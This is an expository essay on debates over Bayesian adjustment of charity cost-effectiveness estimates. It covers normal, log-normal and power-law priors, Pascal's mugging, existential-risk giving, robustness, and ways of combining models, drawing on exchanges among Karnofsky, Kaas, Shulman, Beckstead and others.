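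Ord still found the log-normal's upper tail too thin to account for smallpox eradication and the Green Revolution, and he noted that the distribution excludes programs that do harm. Some programs also save as much money as they cost, so the good they do per net dollar has no limit. Beckstead thought Karnofsky's normal prior was fairly reasonable for direct health charities in poor countries, where people know something about the distribution, but implausible for charity in general.

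Beckstead later offered a partial defence of narrow priors. If the prior describes what a well-informed person could have expected from a donation at the time, a success like smallpox eradication doesn't refute it, just as one large rise in a share price doesn't refute the theory that markets price shares efficiently. A critic would have to show that the success was predictable. This argument weakens Shulman's historical cases, but it weakens the vaccine case less, because donors can know before they give that the cost per life saved is low.

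Shulman's other objection, the "charity doomsday argument", is that a normal prior, and to a lesser extent a log-normal one, implies that humanity almost certainly has no long and populous future. A few million dollars a year over about two decades paid for tracking 90% of the asteroids large enough to repeat the extinction of the dinosaurs. If humanity has a reasonable chance of a long and populous future, some work of this kind does an immense amount of good per dollar, but such a prior makes it overwhelmingly probable that no charity does that much good. Shulman found it absurd that intuitions about charity could all but rule out such a future without empirical evidence. A person with that prior who lived to see spacecraft settle the galaxy would have to conclude that they had gone mad or that someone was faking the evidence. Shulman doubted that Karnofsky would react that way, so he doubted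 that Karnofsky held the prior.

Karnofsky did not find this compelling. He argued that a person can expect humanity to survive because the danger is small. Or the danger may be large, but reduced by many scattered actions, by a few projects that will certainly find funding anyway, or by some charity in the distant future. The doomsday conclusion follows only if survival depends on a particular charity that exists today and cannot close its funding gap without this donor. This is a fair reply about the marginal dollar, but it doesn't justify a prior that would leave someone unable to believe in a settled galaxy even after seeing one.

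### One claim under four priors

To compare the priors, suppose someone estimates that a charity does 10^10 times as much good per dollar as a typical one (the median of the donor's prior). Under the normal model, if the prior's standard deviation equals a typical charity's value and the estimate's standard error is as large as the estimate itself, the estimate raises the donor's expectation by only one ten-billionth of a typical charity's value.

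For a log-normal prior, Amodei's formula applies to logarithms. Let the prior's standard deviation be one order of magnitude and the estimate's error two, so that the truth could easily be 100 times higher or lower. A claim of ten orders of magnitude shrinks to 10/(1 + 2²) = 2, which makes the posterior median 10^2, or 100 times a typical charity. The mean is higher, because on a scale of multiples the values above the median exceed it by far more than the values below fall short. The remaining variance is (1 × 4)/(1 + 4) = 0.8, so the mean is

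100 × exp(½ × 0.8 × (ln 10)²) ≈ 830

Kaas stressed the step from median to mean, because a donor who averages logarithms and converts back will underestimate the expected value. Even after this step, shrinkage has removed about seven of the ten orders of magnitude, and a charity that solid evidence places at 1,000 times the typical value would have a higher expected value. But as long as the error stays fixed, a larger claim always gets a larger adjusted value, and a claim of 10^20 is adjusted to about 83,000.

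This changes if, as Karnofsky assumes, the error grows in proportion to the claim on a logarithmic scale. A claim of ten orders of magnitude then has an error just as large. The posterior median falls to 1.3 times a typical charity and the mean to about 17 times, compared with a mean of 14 before any estimate. The adjusted mean peaks at about 22, for a claim of roughly 475, and falls back toward 14 for larger claims. Karnofsky told Kaas that he had redone his analysis with log-normal distributions and the correct formula for the mean, and that the results hardly changed, which is right given his assumption about error.

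This assumption is very strong, though, because it puts the claim of 10^10 within one standard deviation of both 1 and 10^20. When someone multiplies independent guesses, the variances of their logarithms add up. So if each extra factor of ten takes one more guess of the same quality, the error grows only with the square root of the number of factors. If the error is two orders of magnitude for a claim of 10^10 and scales in this way, the adjusted mean never falls as the claim grows, but it never exceeds about 4,500.

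The spread of the prior matters as well, even for ordinary health charities. David Barry, a reader who commented on GiveWell's August post, took $100 per life saved as the published estimate for treating schistosomiasis, a disease that parasitic worms cause. He supposed that this figure fell in the top 5% of a log-normal prior. If the middle 95% of charities span one order of magnitude, the typical charity saves a life for about $260. If they span four, it costs about $4,500. Barry thought the narrow spread was close to Giving What We Can's view and the wide one to GiveWell's, and that this explained much of their disagreement. (He noticed afterwards that he had not shrunk the $100 figure itself.)

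A power law has a fatter tail. Under it, the chance that a charity's value exceeds X is proportional to 1/X^α, so with α = 1.5 a value ten times larger is about 32 times rarer. Write y for the natural logarithm of the true value. The prior density of y falls as exp(−αy), and an estimate E with a logarithmic error of s multiplies it by

exp(−(y − ln E)²/(2s²))

Completing the square gives a bell curve for y with the same standard deviation s, centred at ln E − αs². The mean of the value itself is the exponential of that centre plus s²/2:

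posterior mean ≈ E × exp(−(α − ½)s²)

The discount depends on α and on the error, but not on the size of the claim. With α = 1.5 and an error of one order of magnitude (s ≈ 2.3), the donor divides the claim by about 200, whether it is 10^10 or 10^20. The divisor grows exponentially with the square of the error, so an error of two orders of magnitude raises it to about 1.6 billion. The formula works only for values far above the minimum that the prior allows. For a claim of 10^10 with the larger error, it gives 6, but much of the bell curve then lies below the minimum, and cutting that part off raises the mean to about 170. This is lower than the 830 that the log-normal prior gave for the same claim, even though the power law has a fatter tail. For a claim of 10^20 with the same error, the power law gives the higher estimate, about 6 × 10^10.

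These figures assume that the estimate is as likely to be too high as too low. Guy Srinivasan, another reader, pointed out under the August post that an unbiased estimate should instead be right on average, which is a different condition when errors multiply the true value. Using that condition raises the log-normal result from 830 to about 7,000 and changes the power law's discount to exp(−(α − 1)s²), so there is no discount at α = 1. Srinivasan reran the log-normal model with this condition and still found it very hard to get a large final value from a very uncertain estimate.

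To avoid the complexity of comparing families of distributions, Kaas used a model with only two possible values. The estimate, E, is right with probability p, and otherwise the reasoning behind it fails and the charity achieves nothing, so the expected value is p × E. If p is one in 10,000, as in the 99.99% concession, a charity claimed to be worth 10^10 typical charities still has the expected value of a million. The value of p depends on the prior odds and the strength of the evidence, which is how many times more likely an estimate of E is when the true value is E than when it is zero. The conclusion therefore depends on whether p falls as E rises. Karnofsky had argued in 2011 that estimates for either-or bets still need to be shrunk toward the prior, because the donor often has to guess p.

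| Prior | Error of the estimate | Adjusted value, claim of 10^10 | Adjusted value, claim of 10^20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | As large as the claim | 10^−10 above average | 10^−20 above average |
| Log-normal | 2 orders of magnitude | 830 | 83,000 |
| Log-normal | As many orders of magnitude as the claim | 17 | 16 |
| Power law, α = 1.5 | 2 orders of magnitude | 170 | 6 × 10^10 |
| Power law, α = 1.5 | As many orders of magnitude as the claim | 2 | 2 |
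| All or nothing | Right with probability 1/10,000 | 10^6 | 10^16 |

(Apart from the normal row, the values are posterior means in multiples of a typical charity.)

The assumption about error matters at least as much as the prior. Kaas noted that when the error equals the distance between the claimed value and that of an ordinary charity, the estimate is at most √e (about 1.65) times as likely if the claim is true as if the charity is ordinary. Evidence that weak can hardly move any prior with a finite mean. Karnofsky made a similar point in GiveWell's November post, crediting a conversation with Amodei. He wrote that for most common distributions, such an estimate becomes nearly flat over the range of values that are plausible under the prior, so it has almost no effect.

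The finite-mean condition leads to Karnofsky's own test for a prior, which is whether the chance of an impact of at least X falls faster than X rises. A power law passes only if α is above 1. With α = 1.5, each tenfold range of X adds about a third as much to the expected value as the range before it, so the total is finite. At α = 1, every range adds the same amount, so the donor would expect infinite good from an arbitrary donation before seeing any evidence. Karnofsky's intuition was that any reasonable prior that passes the test supports his conclusions and that any prior that fails it has strange consequences, but he said he had not proved this.

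### Whether anything justifies an extreme prior

Kaas answered that a prior can pass Karnofsky's test and still leave existential-risk charities ahead. He first worked out how much scepticism would put them behind. An asteroid like the one that killed the dinosaurs strikes about once in 100 million years, so the chance of extinction from such an impact is roughly one in a million per century. Surveys costing about $100 million ruled out an imminent impact. By Kaas's rounding, each $10,000 spent on them saved, in expectation, one existing life and one part in 10^10 of humanity's future. International aid, at $1,000 a life, would save ten people for the same money. The surveys were therefore the better buy for anyone who values the whole future more than about ten times as much as the lives of everyone now alive.

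For AI, he used a figure from a Singularity Summit talk by Anna Salamon of the Singularity Institute, who estimated that research on AI risk saves eight existing lives per dollar in expectation. That is about 10,000 times as many as aid saves. On the all-or-nothing model, the research beats aid unless the estimate has less than about one chance in 10,000 of being right. Counting future people makes the break-even probability much lower.

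Kaas guessed that Salamon's figure was too high, but not by a factor of 10,000. He also acknowledged that he was comparing unlike things, because the aid figure comes from directly handing out goods such as mosquito nets, while the AI figure concerns research into what would help. His break-even probability shows how wrong the estimate could be before aid looked better, but it isn't evidence that the estimate is close to right.

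To show that a small prior probability need not settle the matter, he took a power law with α = 1.5 and measured charities by lives saved per million dollars, with a minimum of 10. The chance that a random charity saves at least 1,000 lives, as he supposed the best international aid does, is (10/1,000)^1.5, or 1 in 1,000. The chance that one saves at least 100,000, as existential-risk work might, is 1 in 1,000,000. But nearly all of those million charities are obviously not outstanding opportunities. Since the best one would save 100 times as many lives, the donor needs only to narrow the million down to a hundred candidates to do better, in expectation, than with a charity certain to save 1,000.

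Raising an aid charity's probability from 1 in 1,000 to an even chance takes evidence that favours it by about 1,000 to 1. An existential-risk charity would then match it with a probability of 1 in 200, which takes evidence of about 5,000 to 1. The evidence for the existential-risk charity therefore has to be about five times as strong, a much smaller gap than the one between the two prior probabilities.

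People do overcome far smaller priors. Kaas observed that when you meet an acquaintance in a foreign city, the odds against its being that person may have been billions to one, yet within moments you are nearly certain. But an argument about AI is a different kind of evidence from a familiar face, because a stranger rarely looks exactly like your friend, while a mistaken calculation of impact can easily produce an enormous number. Kaas thought ordinary feel-good charities hardly ever produce plausible calculations of extreme effectiveness, so having one is strong evidence. Karnofsky thought such calculations were common and few of the actions they recommended had ever worked out. The strength of the evidence depends on how common convincing but wrong calculations are, and neither man had a count of them.

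Kaas suggested past examples, including religious claims about the afterlife, schemes for permanent social change, and attempts to intervene at decisive moments in nuclear arms races. He argued that a few failures should not weigh heavily. If each of ten projects really had a 10% chance of an enormous success, all ten would still fail 35% of the time. This reasoning works for a 10% chance, but no record of failures could test a claimed chance of one in a billion.

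Kaas found the other grounds for an extreme prior weak too. Karnofsky had appealed to people's own experience of what actions usually achieve, but people mostly observe small effects that they can trace to themselves, and nobody has watched an effect last longer than a lifetime. Someone who has seen a million white swans in the northern hemisphere may doubt that the first swan in the south will be black, but isn't entitled to put the odds at a million to one against it. A donor might also argue that if such good giving opportunities existed, others would have taken them. Kaas replied that donors might have neglected AI risk because it was hard to think about, sounded absurd, and divided the experts, though he granted that these facts were also some evidence that the problem wasn't real.

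For donors who think their prior is that low, he proposed imagining a coin that always lands heads if humanity has an astronomically large future that people today can protect, and is fair otherwise. Each head doubles the odds of such a future. Anyone who would change their mind after a few dozen heads in a row can't have started with a probability like 10^−2000, which would take more than 6,600 heads to overcome.

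The coin test works very well for showing that someone is less certain than they claim, but it is less useful for judging a particular charity. If forty heads would bring a donor to even odds, the donor started at about one in a trillion. In the earlier example with 10^16 future people, the AI charity offered 10 million expected lives, and multiplying by one in a trillion leaves a hundred-thousandth of a life. With 10^30 future people, it would leave a billion lives. The test also covers only whether people can protect a vast future, so the donor would need a second one for whether this charity helps to do so.

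Priors that fail Karnofsky's test raise a different problem. Some theorists assign higher probabilities to simpler hypotheses, meaning those with shorter descriptions. But a short description can name an inconceivably large number, and Shulman pointed out that laws of physics that permit huge payoffs needn't be much more complicated than laws that don't. The promised payoff can therefore grow much faster than its probability falls, so that expected value favors paying the mugger. Kaas listed several ways to avoid this result, including a bounded utility function, under which extra lives eventually add almost nothing to the value of an outcome. Karnofsky rejected that option because he was willing to act on a tiny chance of saving any number of lives if he had confidence in the figures.

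Kaas also discussed the economist Robin Hanson's idea that the chance of deciding the fate of N other people should fall in proportion to 1/N, because only about one person in N can be in that position. Yudkowsky calculated that a claim to affect 10^50 lives would then need 166 bits of evidence, the equivalent of 166 heads from Kaas's coin. Yudkowsky thought this was conceivably achievable, while another commenter thought it was a lot to expect from a novel argument. Yudkowsky also warned against taking a prior of 10^−50 at face value and then citing human overconfidence only to discount the evidence. The warning is fair, because someone who distrusts tiny probabilities has to distrust them in priors too.

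### Karnofsky's answer

Karnofsky replied in the comments and began by agreeing with Kaas's title. In his view, shrinkage defeats the case for a charity that relies on the size of the stakes without a strong argument that it can make a difference. He had never held that it defeats the case for existential-risk charity in general. Kaas conceded that he had not emphasised this enough. Karnofsky had taken the same position in 2011, when he called reducing asteroid risk a plausibly promising area that he had not yet studied enough.

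His main objection was that Kaas had misread the prior, which describes an action's merit relative to other possible actions, not the number of lives it saves. Suppose one action has a 10^−10 chance of saving 10^30 lives, and another has a 50% chance of saving one. A donor who ranks the first action 10^20 times higher may have overestimated its chance of working, underestimated what the second could achieve, overlooked other consequences of either, or made some other mistake. A donor can therefore doubt the ratio without assigning a near-zero probability to humanity having a vast future. This also answers the charity doomsday argument, which depends on the assumption that only a few special interventions affect that future.

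He was thinking mainly of flow-through effects, the indirect and long-run results of doing good. A child who survives may help others, who help others in turn, which slightly changes humanity's prospects. If ordinary charity also affects the distant future, a larger future raises the value of both charities.

Kaas had roughly calculated one such effect. He supposed that a poor country of 100 million people brings forward the settlement of space by a month, or 1/1.2 billion of a year per person. Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg estimate that each year of delay loses about one of the 6.3 billion galaxies that humanity could reach at close to the speed of light. On these figures, averting 730 deaths with a $400,000 donation to VillageReach brings settlement forward by 19 seconds, which is worth about one part in 10^16 of the future. The AI charity's one-in-a-billion reduction in risk is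 still worth about 10 million times as much.

But flow-through effects cap the AI charity's lead at a factor of 10 million on these figures, whereas without them the lead keeps growing as the donor assumes a larger future population. Faster settlement may not be the main flow-through effect, either. Karnofsky believed that economic and technological progress also lowers the risk of extinction. If averting those 730 deaths reduced that risk by even one in a trillion, the AI charity would lead by a factor of only 1,000.

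Nobody has measured that one in a trillion either, and it could have the opposite sign. Kaas noted that growth might make dangerous technologies arrive before society can handle them. He also thought it would be quite a coincidence if the best way to save lives in poor countries were also the best way to protect the species. Even so, Kaas, who had learned of the argument only partway through writing his post, agreed that counting flow-through effects leaves a gap that is no longer astronomical. He still guessed that direct work on existential risk would do more good, because so few people had thought carefully about it that easy gains probably remained. Shulman had similarly suggested in an earlier exchange that vaccinating children might be a billionth as cost-effective as focused work on existential risk, but probably not 10^20 times less cost-effective.

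Karnofsky also rejected the idea that a tiny probability expresses great confidence. Suppose someone draws a random whole number between 1 and 10^100. Some of those numbers must have a probability of 10^−100 or less, yet if the person reports drawing one of them, a listener will immediately think it more likely than not that they did. Karnofsky proposed thinking of a probability as a best guess about how often a claim would prove true in many simulated worlds, which a person can make with very little confidence.

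This agrees with what Kaas said about meeting a friend abroad, and it answers anyone who thinks a very low prior must be an error. But it doesn't help much with choosing between charities. A report of a random number is very strong evidence because someone misreporting it would have no reason to pick that particular number. A person with a mistaken theory about saving the world, however, will quite naturally arrive at a large number of lives saved, so a large estimate is weaker evidence.

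Karnofsky also disputed a comparison by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, quoted by Kaas, in which lowering existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than 10 million years in settling space. He saw no clear reason to think that lowering the risk by that much would be easier than avoiding such a delay. He thought a fantastically difficult task can sound easy when described as a small probability.

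By the end, Karnofsky had given up the literal normal prior, and Kaas had given up the astronomical gap between the two kinds of charity. Kaas also acknowledged that his argument covered only charities that do more good than harm, which a donor to AI research can't take for granted. Both held that a donor should support an existential-risk charity only if it makes a strong overall case for its impact, not just because even a tiny chance of success would be worth a lot. Karnofsky expected them to disagree about how strong that case has to be, and probably about whether MIRI had made one.

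## What robustness is, and whether it should change a decision

Karnofsky wanted a strong overall case before anyone gave to an existential-risk charity. In his second essay on the subject, *Sequence thinking vs. cluster thinking* (GiveWell, June 2014), he called this kind of strength robustness. He defined the robustness of a view as roughly the odds that he would still hold it if he gained more information, more perspectives and more intelligence. For a calculation, it is the odds that improving the calculation would leave the conclusion much the same. He admitted that the definition needed sharpening.

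The claim that VillageReach prevents some deaths is robust. The claim that it prevents one death for every $545 is less robust, because a better estimate could easily change the figure. Karnofsky thought this difference should affect what donors do. A standard argument in decision theory implies that it shouldn't affect a single choice made today.

### Robustness, precision and attitudes to risk

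A robust judgement need not be precise. *Modeling Extreme Model Uncertainty* (Karnofsky 2014), a technical companion to the essay, gives the example of being offered Apple shares at half their market price. A buyer can be confident that this is a good deal without knowing how likely the shares are to reach any particular price. Conversely, a spreadsheet that puts the cost of saving a life at $4,312.77 but omits staff salaries is precise but not robust.

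A robust probability can also be very low. A ticket in a fair lottery of ten million will almost certainly lose, and no research before the draw would change its odds.

Risk aversion is a dislike of variation in possible outcomes. A risk-averse person prefers a certain $50 to a coin flip for $100, even though the coin's odds are perfectly robust.

Ambiguity aversion is a preference for known odds over unknown ones. Suppose one urn holds 50 red balls and 50 black, another holds 100 balls in an unknown mix of the two colours, and drawing a red ball pays $100. Many people choose the known urn, and they choose it again if black pays instead, although the unknown urn can't hold fewer than 50 of both colours. Under one formal rule for this preference, a person calculates the bet's expected value for every probability they consider possible, then takes a weighted average of the highest and lowest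 values, with more weight on the lowest. If they think the unknown urn holds between 25 and 75 red balls, the expected value of a bet on red is between $25 and $75. With three quarters of the weight on the lowest value, the bet is worth $37.50 to them, compared with $50 for the known urn.

Risk aversion and ambiguity aversion can favor different choices. Suppose a catastrophe would destroy 100 units of good, and a donor can either lower its chance by one percentage point or add one unit for certain. Both options are worth one unit in expectation. A risk-averse donor prefers to lower the chance of catastrophe, because that helps where things would go worst. But if the reduction could be anything from zero to two points, it is worth only half a unit under the three-quarters rule, which gives three-quarters of the weight to the lowest estimate and one-quarter to the highest. An ambiguity-averse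 donor who uses that rule therefore takes the certain gain.

Karnofsky's argument requires neither attitude. Shrinkage moves an estimate toward what the other evidence implies, which can raise or lower it. Some readers thought he meant that donors should treat every uncertain probability as tiny, an approach he called highly flawed. He had always regarded GiveWell itself as a speculative long shot.

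### Two bets worth $50

The technical companion opens with two bets. In one, you win $100 if a fair coin lands heads, so your expected winnings are $50. In the other, you win $100 if a business you know very little about goes public. Your best guess is a 60% chance, which you lower to 50% to be conservative, so your expected winnings are again $50. Karnofsky wanted a framework that gives these two estimates different weight.

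He began from the idea that people judge an action with several models. A model here is any way of getting from a proposed action to an estimate of its expected value, so it can be a spreadsheet or a rule of thumb such as "my investments usually fail". The framework has four steps:

1. List the models, m_1 to m_n.
2. Write down the expected value that each one gives for the action, e_1 to e_n.
3. For each model, consider what it would give if someone corrected its mistakes and added what is missing. Nobody knows this figure, so describe it with a probability distribution, F_i, centred on e_i. Its standard deviation, u_i, measures how fragile the model is.
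4. Combine the distributions.

If the distributions are normal and their errors are uncorrelated, the combined estimate is an average in which each model's weight is one over the square of its u:

combined value = (e_1/u_1² + … + e_n/u_n²) / (1/u_1² + … + 1/u_n²)

The shrinkage formula X/(1 + s²) is the case with two models, the estimate and a prior with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

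Karnofsky supposed that only a third of your past bets have paid off. As an illustration, suppose this record implies that a bet that could pay $100 is worth about $33, with a u of $10. The coin and business calculations both gave $50, but the coin's u is $1 and the business's is $20. Combining each with your record gives $49.80 for the coin and about $37 for the business. If each bet costs $40, you should take the coin and decline the business.

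F_i describes how good an action would look to a better-informed judge, not how it will turn out. Karnofsky expected that several of a naive investor's 100 investments would gain enormously, but he would still give each one a negative expected value at the time of purchase. Similarly, he could believe that some donations will do an extraordinary amount of good and doubt that anyone can pick them out beforehand.

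Karnofsky then applied the framework to a claim that a donation will save 10^50 lives. Someone unsure how likely the claim is might give it a probability of one in a million, because anything lower sounds overconfident, and calculate that the donation would save 10^44 lives in expectation. He objected that this person has turned confusion into near-certainty that the donation is overwhelmingly valuable. One in a million also can't be the minimum probability for every such claim. If ten million strangers each claim to be the only person who can save the world, at most one of them is right, so the probabilities can't total more than one. Giving each stranger a one-in-a-million chance would make them total ten.

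In his framework, the improved estimate for such a claim could fall almost anywhere from about zero to 10^49 lives. A distribution that wide is nearly flat across the range where ordinary donations fall, so it hardly changes the prior, as in his 2011 argument. Nobody has to give the claim an infinitesimal probability.

He repeated that none of this rules out giving to charities that try to prevent extinction. After reviewing the piece, MIRI asked him to note that it believed it was working on a high-probability risk.

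### Medians, means and rival theories

Karnofsky and Jacob Steinhardt also built a worked example with three models whose distributions have extremely fat tails. They wanted to pre-empt the complaint that thin tails were doing the work. They originally reported medians as if these were expected values. Owen Cotton-Barratt, a mathematician, pointed this out in the comments on GiveWell's post, and Karnofsky added a disclaimer and gave both sets of figures:

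| | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 22,545 | 156,373,660,163 |
| Model 2 | 1,456 | 2,463 |
| Model 3 | 512 | 2,495 |
| All three combined | 961 | 5,289 |
| Combined, with model 1 far more optimistic and far less certain | 896 | 5,310 |
| Combined, with a more robust model | 6,569 | 11,674 |

Expected value depends on the mean, and in this example the combined mean is 5.5 times the median. Cotton-Barratt thought the wildly optimistic version of model 1 had more than doubled the mean, which would have undermined the example, but he seems to have read the wrong variant. The wildly optimistic version raised the mean by less than half a percent, while the more robust model more than doubled it. Karnofsky's point therefore holds here for means as well as medians.

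The result depends heavily on how Karnofsky combined the models, though. Beckstead's first instinct was to average the models' expected values, weighting each by the probability that its model is the right one. With equal probabilities, the average is about 52 billion, roughly ten million times Karnofsky's 5,289. Even if model 1 has only one chance in a million of being right, the average is about 159,000, nearly all of it from model 1.

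Beckstead's rule treats the models as rival theories, exactly one of which is true. Karnofsky's rule treats them as rough measurements of the same thing, which he thought was the more common situation in real decisions. Cotton-Barratt thought neither assumption can be strictly right.

Evaluating an AI charity involves both situations. A cost-effectiveness estimate and the record of similar charities are two rough measures of the charity's merit, so averaging them makes sense. The theory that machines could escape human control within decades and the theory that they could not are rivals, and a donor who is unsure which is true should weigh what the charity would achieve under each. If the alarming theory has a decent chance of being true, it would be a mistake to give it little weight because its details are uncertain.

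Beckstead also tested the formula on a simple case. One model gives 1,000 with a u of 10, and another gives 10,000 with a u of 100. The combined value is

(1,000/10² + 10,000/100²) / (1/10² + 1/100²) ≈ 1,089

He thought 1,089 was far too low, because the model with the higher figure makes a value near 1,000 almost impossible. Swapping the two errors changes the answer to about 9,911, and he saw no justification for such a large change. Karnofsky defended 1,089 by arguing that the other model rules out a high value even more firmly, and he thought the case seemed strange only because the two distributions hardly overlap.

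Cotton-Barratt's diagnosis is more convincing. When two models give radically different answers with similar confidence, at least one of them is probably badly wrong. If the stated errors were right, the gap of 9,000 would be about 90 standard deviations. A sensible person would look for the mistake rather than conclude that the truth lies in between and both models were unlucky. The formula's result also depends on the choice of scale. Each model's error is 1% of its own figure, so on a logarithmic scale they get equal weight, and the combined value is about 3,160.

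### Flat models and near-duplicates

For fat-tailed models, Karnofsky and Steinhardt used geometric pooling, which multiplies the n models' probability densities together and takes the nth root. The advantage of this method is that it counts new evidence only once. If a discovery multiplies every model's density by the same factor, the pooled density changes by that factor too. Without the root, it would change by the factor's nth power, as if the discovery had happened n times. Steinhardt cited a proof that, apart from some degenerate cases, only geometric pooling has this property while treating all the models alike. Cotton-Barratt replied that Beckstead's approach also handles new evidence correctly if the donor updates the probability of each model along with its contents.

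He then found a case in which geometric pooling fails to serve its purpose. Adding a completely uninformative model should not change the result, but pooling a sensible density with a flat one produces the square root of the sensible density, which has a much fatter tail.

For example, the power law with α = 1.5 has a mean of 3, measured in multiples of the smallest possible value. Pooling it with a model that spreads its probability evenly over everything up to 10^10 raises the mean to about ten million, and extending the flat model to 10^20 raises it much further. The vaguest model in the set now determines the expected value, which is what Karnofsky wanted to prevent. Steinhardt agreed with Cotton-Barratt. Steinhardt and Karnofsky had originally multiplied the densities without taking the root, and had forgotten to revise their claim about flat models when they changed the method. Karnofsky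 accepted that geometric pooling fails in some cases, but maintained that it usually preserves the behaviour he wanted.

Cotton-Barratt also asked what counts as a separate model. Suppose models A and B are equally reliable and give estimates of 100 and 1,000, which average 550. If someone then adds a slightly altered copy of A that also gives 100, the average falls to 400, though nobody has learned anything.

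Colin Rust, another commenter, supplied a correction for this. Put the variances and covariances of the models' errors in a matrix V, and let W be its inverse. The best linear combination, meaning the one with the smallest error variance, is

(sum of W_ij × e_j over all i and j) / (sum of W_ij over all i and j)

If the errors of A and its near-copy have a correlation of 0.99, this gives about 549, almost the same as before. Rust also noted that the weights require only finite variances, not normal distributions. The power law with α = 1.5 doesn't have a finite variance.

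Covariances also give the general limit on what extra models can add. Suppose there are n models, each with error variance s², and any two of their errors have correlation ρ. The variance of their average is the sum of all the variances and covariances divided by n²:

[n × s² + n(n − 1) × ρs²]/n² = s²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

As n grows, the second term vanishes, but ρs² remains. Dividing s² by this variance shows how many independent models would be as informative:

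| Correlation between errors | 4 models | 10 models | 100 models | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 10 | 100 | none |
| 0.1 | 3.1 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.25 |

If a donor asks ten experts about AI and they all formed their views by reading the same few authors, the donor may have little more than one opinion. Karnofsky conceded that assuming independence exaggerates what each extra model adds. He later relayed Steinhardt's point that only the plain product assumes independence, while geometric pooling assumes high dependence. With n identical normal models, the product has the variance that the formula gives for ρ = 0, and the geometric pool has the variance for ρ = 1. The right variance usually lies between the two, and the donor has to estimate the correlation to find it.

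How models are weighted affects real grants. *GiveWell's Change Our Mind contest, cost-effectiveness, and water quality interventions* (2023) discusses an attempt to improve GiveWell's estimate of how many deaths clean water prevents by combining direct evidence on mortality with an indirect estimate. Depending on how much weight each model gets, the estimated benefits are about 50% lower or 40% higher than GiveWell's earlier figure. For one program, the indirect model got three quarters of the weight because its variance was lower, and the estimate fell by about 20%. Low variance justifies extra weight only if it reflects everything that could be wrong with the model, including the possibility that the indirect method is misleading. The long-run remedy is to collect more data on deaths.

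### Whether expecting to change your mind matters

Suppose a week of research on the business would put its chance of going public at either 20% or 80%, and you think the two findings are equally likely. Your probability today must be their average, 50%, so the bet is worth $50. Any other pair of equally likely findings that averages 50% gives the same answer. If you expected research to lower your probability on average, you should already have lowered it. So if your 50% reflects everything you know, the bet is worth as much as the same bet on a coin flip, however far you expect research to move your estimate.

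This is the central objection to giving robustness a weight of its own. Nate Soares of MIRI made a similar point about the distinction between ordinary and Knightian uncertainty, in a passage that Coverage Critic's *The Optimizer’s Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions* quotes. Whatever people call their uncertainty, he wrote, they "still have to cash out all your uncertainty into a credence" in order to act. (A credence is a degree of belief, expressed as a probability.)

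In the standard theory, robustness does matter when you can learn something before choosing. Suppose the business bet costs $45. Buying it now gains $5 in expectation. If you do the research first, you will buy only after the good finding, which gains $35 half the time, or $17.50 on average. The research is therefore worth up to $12.50, while research on the fair coin is worth nothing. A donor with a fragile estimate for an AI charity has a good reason to investigate or wait but, on this view, no reason to discount the estimate.

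Karnofsky replied that the probabilities people give in practice don't reflect everything they know. When you ask yourself "At what odds would I bet on this?", you usually consult only one of your models. To get an overall probability, you would have to combine every possible improved version of all your models, which is much harder than judging whether an action is a good idea.

He gave the example of a flying spaghetti monster behind his head. He would hesitate to offer million-to-one odds against it because he could lose so much. On the usual interpretation of betting tests, this hesitation implies that he gives it a probability of at least one in a million. But he would rather not bet on either side at such odds, so we can infer very little about his beliefs from his hesitation.

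This reply accepts the arithmetic but denies that it applies. It also gives robustness a limited role. A fragile estimate probably leaves something out, and the remedy is to include it. Once that has been included, the result is an ordinary expected value, and there is no reason to discount it again.

Karnofsky sometimes asked for more than this, writing that the business estimate deserves less weight even if its 50% already tries to include a Bayesian adjustment. Whether he was right depends on what the adjustment covered. If you lowered your guess from 60% to 50% because most of your bets fail, adjusting it toward your record again counts the same evidence twice, as Kaas had warned. If you lowered it out of general caution, your record is still new information. One way to tell is to ask whether you would have said 50% even with an excellent record.

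### Numbers that nobody has

Christian Smith, who had led GiveWell's main cost-effectiveness analyses, doubted that donors could make these adjustments at all. In a 2019 article for Coverage Critic, he described using shrinkage as a "wrong-way reduction", the writer David Chapman's term for replacing a hard problem with a simple method that needs something people don't usually have. Smith thought shrinkage works well for an organisation that has many past estimates and careful measurements of how they turned out, but that charity evaluators rarely have these.

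Smith used his own guesses as an example. Asked for the probability that someone will emulate a whole human brain on a computer in his lifetime, he might start at one in 10,000, reconsider and say one in 100, and then compromise on one in 1,000. For a project that would save a million lives if this happened, the expected value would go from 100 lives to 10,000 and then to 1,000, even though he had learned nothing new. He called such figures hazy probabilities and warned against treating them like the odds of a coin toss.

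Karnofsky's framework adds another hazy number for each model, u_i, which someone has to choose. Doubling u_i cuts the model's weight relative to the others to about a quarter of what it was. The framework makes the consequences of fragility explicit, but the donor still has to guess how fragile each model is.

Smith also thought Karnofsky was wrong to call his informal method Bayesian. Anyone who can draw their prior can do the Bayesian calculation, even if they can't justify the prior well. Because Karnofsky said such calculations were rarely reasonable, Smith suspected that Karnofsky's intuitions didn't amount to a prior. He thought they were ordinary critical thinking, which he approved of, under a mathematical name that made it sound more reliable than it was.

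His own advice was close to what Karnofsky did in practice. He recommended looking at opportunities through several models, asking experts who think differently, and funding programs whose results appear soon enough to test the models. Like Karnofsky, he thought bednets did well by this standard, and he also cited the evidence for each step from net to mosquito to infection. But his critique doesn't remove the problem Soares raised, because a donor who declines to put a number on the AI charity still has to decide whether to give to it.

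### Planning for your own mistakes

Someone who distrusts their probabilities can try to correct for possible errors in advance. *Planning for Pascal's Mugging* (Russell 2022) explores this in a dialogue between Pascal, who has just given his wallet to a mugger, and his friend Arnauld. Pascal expects to meet more muggers, each promising a vast number of happy days in exchange for a wallet worth one happy day. Arnauld asks him to plan his response now, knowing that he may misjudge how strongly the evidence suggests that a mugger is honest.

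In the simplest case, half of all muggers have a 10^−16 chance of being honest, and half have a 10^−20 chance. Pascal can't tell them apart, so their average chance of being honest is about 5 × 10^−17, whatever he estimates on the spot. Each mugger offers a reward that looks like a 50% profit by Pascal's own estimate. If he estimates 10^−16, the mugger offers 1.5 × 10^16 days. The true expected value of that offer is only 0.75 days, so he should plan to refuse. If he estimates 10^−20, the mugger has to offer 1.5 × 10^20 days, which has a true expected value of about 7,500 days. Pascal should therefore plan to refuse the muggers who seem more honest and pay those who seem less honest. Arnauld explains that a surprisingly low estimate is more likely to be too low than too high.

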